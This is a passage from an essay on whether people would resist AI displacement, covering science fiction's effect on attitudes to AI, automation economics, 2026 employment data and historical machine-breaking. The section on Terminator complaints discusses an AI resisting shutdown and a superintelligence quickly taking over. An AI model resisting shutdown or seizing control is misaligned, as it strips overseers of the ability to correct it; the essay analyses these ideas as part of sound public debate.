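Yudkowsky thought science fiction misleads people partly because writers choose events for their entertainment value. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a successful defence against robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. Audiences want a struggle against an enemy the heroes can see and have some chance of beating.

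The other reason is that a story is extremely specific. Yudkowsky measured this in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. As an illustration, picking out a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might take 100 bits, enough to single out one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits, only about four candidates remain, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach a shortlist. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that narrowing and let a scriptwriter choose the scenario. Even if she answers no, she has spent her time on that scenario instead of likelier ones.

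Yudkowsky's evidence was his own conversations, which show that people mention films but not that films changed their minds. Viewers can also learn something legitimate from a plot. For example, *Colossus* contains an argument about what happens when a government gives up the ability to overrule a machine. A viewer can judge that argument on its merits, but she would be wrong to count the film's ending as evidence for it.

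### Surveys and experiments

If people who watch science fiction fear AI more, the films may have frightened them. Or people who already think a lot about technology may both watch more science fiction and worry more. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by randomly assigning what people watch.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran such an experiment on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Activists who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears people picked up from films. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they describe in Good Authority, a political science website. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Before asking about the weapons, they also asked half the participants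 which science fiction films and series they had seen, so that robots from films would be fresh in their minds, and they asked the other half afterwards.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label made no difference to support for a ban. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and answering the film questions first increased opposition only among the most devoted fans. The difference between fans and everyone else is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to be fans. The effect of question order is better evidence because the order was random, although it comes from a small part of the sample. When participants explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

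For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. The first survey asked what came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11% named science fiction, and 35 people, or about 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 13% described AI as dangerous or out of control, but people who watched more science fiction were no more likely to do so.

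Watching science fiction also did not predict whether people supported AI or how their support changed over the six months. Brewer and colleagues suggest that friendly robots such as Data in *Star Trek* may offset the menacing ones. They did find differences within the audience. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predicted support of regular viewers who also followed technology news closely was 2.89, compared with 2.30 for people who followed the news as closely but did not watch science fiction. Among regular viewers, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77 and those who never did scored 2.65. Perhaps the news made the friendly robots seem more realistic, while people talked more about the frightening ones. These combinations explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes, so they are a minor influence at most. Surveying the same people twice makes it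 easier to separate cause from effect than surveying them once, but something else about the viewers could still explain the pattern.

In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support making other planets habitable and mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. The link to support for making planets habitable was indirect: people who watched more felt more immersed while watching, and those who felt more immersed were more supportive. Because the survey took every measurement at once, it cannot show whether science fiction made people enthusiastic or whether they watched it because they already were. Television has often shown uploaded minds in torment, yet regular viewers liked the idea of uploading more than other people did, so a frightening story evidently does not have to turn its audience against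 the technology.

The clearest evidence that fiction can change political attitudes comes from stories about human tyrants. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 people of college age. Some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young people rebel against a cruel elite, and watched scenes from the film. They were then more likely than people who saw nothing to say that violent rebellion can be justified, by about seven or eight percentage points each time (Jones and Paris, Good Authority). Neither violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car films nor real news footage of protesters facing tear gas in Thailand had this effect, so the story of rebellion, rather than the violence, seems to be the cause.

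Stories in which ordinary people rise up can make rising up seem more acceptable, at least for a short time. This gives some support to the second step of the fight-back argument, that people will want to resist. But participants only said what they thought could be justified, right after watching, and the villains were human rulers backed by police. Nobody has shown that such stories make resisting a helpful machine seem more acceptable.

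In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how fiction affects people's imagination. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students described the worst and best futures with AI they could imagine, and said separately what they thought was likely to happen. Most could immediately describe a bad future, full of uprisings and machine dictators, and roughly a third just named a film and expected the interviewer to understand. Good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap".

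Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one of them said. This is close to what Yudkowsky described. But most students thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films too negative. Students interviewed after ChatGPT was released relied less on films and more on their own experience.

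Sixty students in one city cannot represent the public, and without a comparison group the interviews cannot prove that films caused the gap. It may exist because disaster is easier to describe than contentment. The students' timescale matters more for the fight-back argument, because people who recognise a danger but expect it in their great-grandchildren's lifetime have little reason to resist it now.

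*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. In the experiment, 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading a set of articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions used human terms, such as "how they think", while others referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". The human wording made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result on the last was inconclusive. This agrees with the finding that the words "killer robots" do not frighten people by themselves.

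A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and some of their opinions did change. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. For the view that AI is good for society, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it had not. For confidence in safety testing, the figure was 37, but this finding is less secure because participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read. Opinions about whether AI would replace human workers apparently did not change, and the results on whether people might lose control of AI were inconclusive. The content of a text therefore seems to matter more than its vocabulary. A two-hour film has a great deal of content, so the weak effect of a label does not prove that films are harmless. However, if explicit warnings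 did not change what people expected about work, a film about robot soldiers is unlikely to do so.

### Complaints about the Terminator

In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI had a Terminator in it. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology. People on both sides of the debate over AI risk dislike the Terminator image, for opposite reasons.

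The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think science fiction makes people afraid of something that will not happen. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the evolution of primates. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct but did not shape AI, so a machine has no reason to seek power unless someone gives it one. Zador and LeCun worry that fear of a robot takeover distracts people from likelier harms, such as AI weapons and lost jobs.

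Many people who fear a takeover also reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called it ridiculous to imagine robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity. skluug, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the computer "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. This resembles Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's point that a system with a goal has a reason to resist a shutdown. The hatred Piper described is easier to find in *The Matrix*, where one of the machines' agents calls humanity a plague.

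This reply also weakens Zador and LeCun's case. They show that AI need not inherit an instinct to survive, but Skynet's behaviour does not depend on one. An ordinary task from people could give a machine enough reason to protect itself. Whether real systems will behave like Skynet depends on whether they pursue goals persistently enough for a shutdown to count as an obstacle, which a film cannot establish. More Americans in the Quinnipiac poll worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself, so the Terminator has not distracted the public from other fears.

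The opposite complaint is that films like *The Terminator* make the danger look too easy to recognise and fight. Yudkowsky wrote that *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, whereas a much more intelligent machine might win almost at once. skluug concedes that the war in *The Terminator* is a roughly fair fight and that the machines never do anything very clever, probably because there would be no film if people had no chance. In that respect, skluug says, the real risk would be "worse than Terminator". People who expect a war like the one in the film may wait for an attack that never comes, while AI takes over one useful task after another. Vicsek and Pinter think people can also dismiss a valid warning because it sounds like a film.

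This second complaint bears directly on the fight-back argument, but it has been tested less than the first. The surveys and experiments measured whether people supported AI, opposed certain weapons or would excuse a rebellion, not whether they would expect to see a takeover coming or to win. The Budapest students imagined wars against robots, but some also imagined people who were no longer useful. One of them mentioned *WALL-E*, a film in which machines look after idle humans, so films can evidently supply an image of quiet replacement too.

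Fiction may even help people act in time. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, credits the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for watching for asteroids. The films came out after a real comet hit Jupiter, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed themselves. Asteroids are also unusually easy to act on collectively, because no company makes money from them and no government fears that a rival will get one first.

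## What earlier automation did to jobs and wages

Over the past two centuries, machines have replaced workers in weaving sheds, telephone exchanges and car plants. Later generations usually found other work, but many of the people who lost their jobs never recovered what they had lost. People who are relaxed about AI often argue that it will create new jobs, as earlier machines always have. If they are right, few workers will become obsolete and there is little need to fight back. But it is not clear that new jobs will keep appearing if machines can do nearly everything.

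### How machines change the demand for labour

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, such as weaving cloth, checking an invoice or calming an angry customer. Employers give each task to people or machines, depending on which is cheaper. The model describes three ways technology changes the demand for labour. When machines take over tasks, the displacement effect lowers the share of income that goes to workers. Cheaper production also increases output, and this productivity effect raises demand for the labour that employers still use. The reinstatement effect occurs when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises workers' share again.

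Total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share of it, so the effects multiply:

total pay after ÷ total pay before = productivity effect × displacement effect × reinstatement effect

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. People do 60 of them, so labour's share is 60%. Machines then take 10 of those tasks, which cuts labour's share to 50%, or 0.833 times what it was. Later, 8 new tasks appear and people do all of them. People now do 58 of 108 tasks, which raises their share to about 53.7%, or 1.074 times 50%. Together the two changes multiply total pay by 0.833 × 1.074, or about 0.895, so output must grow by about 11.7% to bring total pay back to its old level. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

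| What happens | Tasks people do | All tasks | Labour's share | Output growth that keeps total pay level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 60% | – |
| Machines take 10 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| Machines take 10, 8 new human tasks appear | 58 | 108 | 53.7% | 11.7% |
| Machines take 10, 25 new human tasks appear | 75 | 125 | 60% | 0% |
| Machines take 50 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 500% |

Restoring labour's share takes 25 new tasks for every 10 lost, because each new task also adds to the total number of tasks. But workers as a group can still gain from a smaller share if the economy grows enough, which depends partly on how good the machines are. If the 10 tasks account for a tenth of all spending and machines do them for 10% less than people did, output rises by only about 1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. One example is the clumsy telephone menu that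 replaced a bank's clerks but made almost nobody richer. As long as people keep plenty of other tasks, a highly productive machine can be better for them than a mediocre one.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their model to American industries, they found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. The rate at which new tasks appear can therefore change. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy that adopts AI. Labour's share settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear and at about 60% if new tasks balance automation. The strength of reinstatement is an assumption of the simulation, so its results cannot predict which will happen.

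### Weavers and telephone operators

British handloom weavers are the best-known casualties of automation. The historian Eric Hobsbawm put a weaver's average weekly wage in Bolton, a cotton town near Manchester, at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and less than 6 shillings by the early 1830s. The power loom caused only part of this fall. Weavers had already lost much of their income by 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn, and cheap machine-spun yarn had drawn many newcomers into the trade. But by 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, even though some weavers had tried to smash them, and handloom wages had no chance of recovering. The number of people weaving cotton by hand fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to about 43,000 in 1850.

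Cotton mills employed about 330,000 workers by 1850, more than twice as many as in 1820, though many were women and children, and older weavers rarely joined them. Mills kept hiring because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. The economist James Bessen found that machines eliminated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of weavers rose.

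The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. Wages later caught up, but by then most people who had started work in 1800 were old or dead.

No one can observe how weavers would have fared in an Industrial Revolution without the power loom. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, had a better comparison for American telephone operators, because similar places often automated the job years apart. The operators, most of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The job became harder to staff as the network grew, because a town's hundredth subscriber adds 99 possible connections. The telephone company AT&T, then the country's largest employer, responded by installing dial telephones, which let callers connect themselves.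 Between 1920 and 1940 it mechanised more than half of the national network, one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephones by 1940. They dated each switch from newspapers and company archives, then used the census to see what young white American-born women, who held most operator jobs, were doing before and after. The number of these women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a switch. Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace those who changed their names when they married.

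Women over 25 who already worked as operators were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Operators of all ages who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had a job a year later, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

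Women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in their employment rate. The share of young working women employed as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by about 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by about 0.5. The youngest women more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less than operating, and women in their early twenties more often took office jobs, which paid about the same. Most of the new secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which looks like reinstatement.

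The evidence that later cohorts found other work is a little uncertain. Dial service eliminated jobs that would have employed about 0.7% of all young women in these cities. The estimated change in their total employment was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was wide. By the usual statistical standard, Feigenbaum and Gross could not exclude a fall of 0.7 percentage points, which would mean that nothing had replaced the lost jobs. It is still more likely that other jobs replaced them, because Feigenbaum and Gross could see which other occupations had grown.

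### Robots and new kinds of work

Industrial robots seem to have reduced employment more clearly. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) measured how exposed each part of the United States was to robots by combining its mix of industries with the progress of robots in each industry. Their data covered 19 industries and 722 commuting zones, which are areas that people live and work within, according to MIT's Sloan business school. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Before 1990, the most exposed areas had followed the same trends as the rest, so an existing decline is less likely to explain these losses.

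That works out to about 3.3 jobs lost nationally for each robot between 1990 and 2007, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, and about 400,000 jobs in all, according to MIT Sloan. These losses came to roughly 0.3% of American jobs, and Acemoglu has himself warned against overstating them. But they fell most heavily on the places that installed the robots, and cheaper cars elsewhere did little to offset them there. A region can also take much longer to find new work for its people than a town whose telephone exchange was automated, and it may never find any.

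The broadest evidence of reinstatement comes from job titles. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared titles in American census records over eight decades to identify new kinds of work. Roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in titles that did not exist in 1940, and 74% among professionals, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports. Some new titles came from new products, growing demand or the splitting of old occupations into specialities, so automation did not create all of that 60%.

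According to SciTechDaily, much of the new work before about 1980 was middle-class factory and office work, while more recent kinds of jobs are often either well-paid professional jobs or low-paid service jobs. Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that help its workers produce more. *New Frontiers* reports that automation has reduced demand for labour more in the last four decades than it did before, while the boost from inventions that help workers has not grown to match. This agrees with what Acemoglu and Restrepo found by a different method.

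Job losses may also show up before new jobs do, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues, and the figures it takes from Autor and colleagues seem to fit. Job titles added in the 1980s, when offices were buying their first personal computers, accounted for only 3.8% of work in 1990, while those added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. But the economist Jeffrey Lin counted new titles from different baselines and found almost the reverse, with 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000. Economists can therefore be confident that much new work has appeared since 1940, but much less confident about when it appeared.

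### Horses and machines that do nearly everything

The argument that work will survive AI because it survived earlier automation rests on a few large waves of technology, all of which left people many tasks that machines could not do. Women who lost work as operators to the dial telephone, for example, could move to typing or waiting tables, which the new technology could not do.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, saying that tractors had first reduced the role of horses in farming and then eliminated it. For most of the nineteenth century, machines had increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses hauled them to and from the stations. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915. The number fell to about 3 million by 1960, after engines became able to plough fields and pull carts too. Someone in 1900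 could have concluded, with good evidence from decades of steam power, that horses would always be needed.

The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

People are much more adaptable than horses, and a displaced operator could learn to type. People can also own machines and vote to tax their owners, though they may lose political influence too if their labour matters less. But adaptability is an advantage only if machines adapt more slowly. The reinstatement effect requires new tasks that people do more cheaply than machines, and it fails if an AI system can learn each new task before people have trained for it. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) extends the task model to the case where machines do every task. In the model, each further step of automation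 lowers labour's share of income, which reaches zero when no tasks are left for people.

In work first published in 2017, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered what wages would be if machines could do almost everything workers do. As in Norbert Wiener's example of the steam shovel, the price of machines puts a ceiling on wages, and that ceiling keeps falling if owners can copy machines cheaply. Income then goes to the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as land or energy. Machines need those things too, and the added demand could push the cost of living above what a person can earn. But the economy as a whole would be richer, so people would be poor only if the gains weren't shared, and the winners could compensate everyone else and still come out ahead.

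One reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should specialise in whatever they give up least to do. Suppose a computer can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. The computer is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for every lesson it teaches, while a person gives up only one. If computers are scarce, it makes sense to use them for contracts and let people teach. The economist Noah Smith has argued on these grounds that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, provided computing power stays scarce.

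The scarcity condition is crucial. If an hour of computing costs $200, the computer's lesson costs $20, and a human teacher can charge up to that. If the price falls to $2, the teacher can charge at most 20 cents. Comparative advantage means people will have work to do, but it does not determine how much that work pays, as the example of Clark's horses shows. Cheap computing would also make many goods cheaper, so 20 cents might buy more than it does now, but not necessarily more land or food.

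People may also want some services from other people, however good the machines are. Chess fans still pay to watch human players, and many patients would rather hear bad news from a doctor than from a screen. In the task model, if people insist on a human for a tenth of what they buy and machines do everything else, labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, and output has to reach six times its old level before total pay recovers. That would take about 90 years at 2% annual growth, or about 19 years at 10%. Workers would do better if people spent a growing share of their money on human company and care as manufactured goods became cheaper, as has happened with many services in the past, and worse if people settled for machines because they were cheaper. Most former weavers and operators would also have to become entertainers, carers or something similar, and some would do those jobs badly.

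### AI and employment so far

AI has not yet caused anything like this. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month.

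The count can be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, because investors prefer that explanation to falling sales. But, as Lichtenberg points out, the count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises and teams that shrink as people leave. Monthly figures also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps its own count, recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. The figure rose to 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

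Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction connected with data centres has 319,000 more jobs than if it had followed the wider trend since 2022. This estimate of growth above a trend can't be directly compared with a count of announced job cuts, so the two figures don't show whether AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and an unemployed graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician quickly.

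Goldman Sachs estimated earlier in 2026 that AI reduced monthly job growth by about 25,000 where it replaced workers and raised it by about 9,000 where it made them more productive, a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). As of June, the bank's figure was about 11,000 a month. Even at the higher rate, a year of losses comes to little more than 0.1% of American jobs.

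Employers outside the United States have had a similar experience. On 1 December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. In the past year, 11% of the firms that use AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of those that don't, and 39% of the AI users had added staff, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Only 9% of the AI-using firms that made cuts said AI was a major factor, and another 24% said it was a minor one. The comparison may make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is, because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI.

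Some occupations have suffered much more than average. Employment in American call centres is 39% below its earlier trend, according to Infobae. Goldman Sachs also sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry.

In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The fall remained after they allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as lost customers. Critics replied that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and that interest rates had risen at about the same time. A Danish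 study from the same year, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations.

Newer evidence adds support for the pattern among young workers. In the OECD survey, 47% of employers who attributed staff cuts at least partly to AI said inexperienced workers had suffered more, while 9% said experienced workers had. But only 1.7% of firms that use AI reported such cuts. Goldman Sachs found that the unemployment gap between entry-level and experienced American workers was 0.6 percentage points wider than its pre-pandemic average. Some companies are hiring fewer graduates instead of dismissing staff. Layoff counts don't include graduates who were never hired. These graduates may never know that AI was the reason, so they are less likely to protest than workers who lose their jobs to it.

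Older workers lose more when they are dismissed. AI displacement has hurt workers aged 35 and over the most, and finding another job takes about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* (2026) reports that people who lose jobs disrupted by technology also take a cut of more than 3% in real earnings and often move into more routine work. The telephone operators had a similar experience. Young women lost openings but mostly found others, while women who had made a career at the switchboard were more likely to stop working.

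Economists' forecasts of further job losses differ. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over the next five years, and thinks even these depend on whether companies choose to build tools that replace workers or help them. Both forecasts could be right if most displaced workers find other jobs, because Acemoglu's figure counts only net losses.

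Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that no wave of AI layoffs came that year, but that Goldman Sachs thinks it is only delayed. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for recessions. If they do so again, many people could lose their jobs at once, when new ones are hard to find. Feigenbaum and Gross found that new work made up for fewer of the telephone operators' lost jobs in cities that the Great Depression had hit hard.

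## How workers resisted earlier machines, and what they won

Over the past four centuries, workers who expected a machine to take their living have often petitioned rulers, rioted, smashed machines or gone on strike rather than wait for new jobs to appear. Because these workers noticed the threat and wanted to resist it, their history is mainly evidence about the later steps of the fight-back argument: acting together, having leverage and making a victory last. Some delayed a machine for decades or accepted it in return for good compensation. Others were hanged, and the machines they opposed still spread.

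### Guilds, towns and kings

Until the eighteenth century, the strongest opponents of new machines were guilds, associations of master craftsmen who held a legal monopoly on their trade in a town. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who feared that a shoemaker with new tools might make 70 shoes a day where others made 20, and so ruin 100 or 200 other shoemakers. He assumed that people would not buy more shoes if shoes became cheaper. Guilds that reasoned this way lobbied rulers against new devices, forbade their own members to use them, and boycotted goods and workers from places that used them.

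The ribbon loom, which let one weaver make several ribbons at once, met this kind of opposition across much of Europe. Weavers in the Dutch city of Leiden caused disturbances over it in the early seventeenth century, and the magistrates prohibited it. Karl Marx listed the decrees that followed in *Capital* (reproduced by Bibliomania). The Dutch government restricted the loom in 1632 and 1639 and allowed it, under conditions, only in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685. The Hamburg authorities burned one in public. A later emperor repeated the ban in 1719, which suggests that people were ignoring it. Weavers in Basel, a Swiss city outside the Empire, had copied a Dutch loom in about 1670 and used it to gain an advantage over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel.

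Monarchs sometimes blocked new machines even when workers had not rioted. According to a story that may be partly legend, Elizabeth I of England denied William Lee a patent for the stocking frame, a knitting machine he invented in 1589, because it would reduce hand knitters to begging. Lee took his frames to France. After his death, his brother brought most of them back to England, where the trade grew despite the queen's refusal. According to *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, from the think tank FEPS, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology as late as the start of the nineteenth century.

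Guilds had power only where rulers enforced their privileges, so manufacturers went elsewhere. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small enclaves where guilds had no authority. The Rhineland was divided into small states, so entrepreneurs got round guild opposition to English textile machines by obtaining factory permits from a neighbouring state. In England, the new machines appeared in Manchester, Leeds and other fast-growing towns without guilds. Guilds remained powerful in Austria, Württemberg and Bavaria, where they blocked innovations well into the nineteenth century.

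Ogilvie concludes from such comparisons that guilds held back innovation on balance. Other historians reply that guilds trained craftsmen and helped techniques to spread, and Ogilvie accepts that guild masters invented some things themselves. But even if Ogilvie is right, guilds could only keep a machine out of their own territory, and could not stop their neighbours from using it and selling the product.

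### The Luddites

In March 1811, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began wrecking stocking frames, the machine that Elizabeth supposedly refused. They became known as Luddites because they signed their threats with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Their own trade had depended on these frames for generations. MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017) notes that the frames had been around since the 1600s and calls the movement "a class protest more than a technological one". The knitters complained that employers were cutting pay, hiring untrained workers and making shoddy stockings by sewing together pieces cut from fabric made on wide frames. They often wrecked the frames of these employers and left others in the same village alone.

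Eric Hobsbawm called frame-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, and the knitters worked in scattered villages where a strike was hard to organise, so breaking frames was one of the few ways to pressure an employer. *Learning from the Luddites*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the Luddites probably knew they could not return to a time before the machines, and that they tried to negotiate higher wages, job security and product quality. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian Merchant, who has written a sympathetic history of the movement, describes it as a power struggle in which bosses used technology as leverage over workers.

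This reading fits Nottinghamshire better than the north. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames that did the same job with far fewer people. Weavers in Lancashire attacked power looms. Better terms could have softened the change for the croppers, but their skill would still have lost most of its value.

Parliament had already removed some of the croppers' legal protection in 1809, when it repealed old laws that included a sixteenth-century ban on another finishing machine, the gig mill. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death. *Automation and its enemies*, by the economists Frey and Rahbari, notes that the government sent 12,000 troops against the rioters, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. The authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

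The Luddites won little. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a while. A bill to regulate the knitting trade passed the House of Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords. According to figures the historian E. P. Thompson quotes, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, when about a third of the county's 3,378 shearmen had no work. John Heathcoat, whose lace machines Luddites wrecked at Loughborough in 1816, moved his business to Devon.

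### The Swing riots

Farm labourers achieved more in 1830, although the courts punished them harshly. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. From August 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England burned farm property, demanded higher wages and sent threatening letters from an imaginary "Captain Swing". By the end of the year they had attacked 514 threshing machines. Altogether there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties.

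A poor harvest, overstretched poor relief and news of revolution in France also contributed, so historians had long disagreed about how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure this in *Rage against the Machines*. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, such as notices of farm sales, and added the machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% in those without a known machine and 26.1% in those with one.

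That comparison alone could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' anger. These parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer riots once the machines had spread. This makes the finding that machines helped cause the riots fairly secure.

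The size of the effect is much less certain. Each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832 by the soil method, but fewer than 0.4 by a simpler calculation. The data missed most machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher had advertised one. If that ratio is typical, each machine in the data represents about nine actual machines, and each actual machine caused closer to 0.7 riots.

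Labourers rioted less over machines where they could look for work in a nearby town. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which many labourers had once kept a cow or some sheep. Both comparisons use the simpler calculation, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

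The government eventually sent troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and shipped nearly 500 to Australia. But local magistrates and farmers were more willing to make concessions. Some Norfolk magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates not to. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. The historian E. J. T. Collins describes others putting their machines away, voluntarily or on their landlords' instructions.

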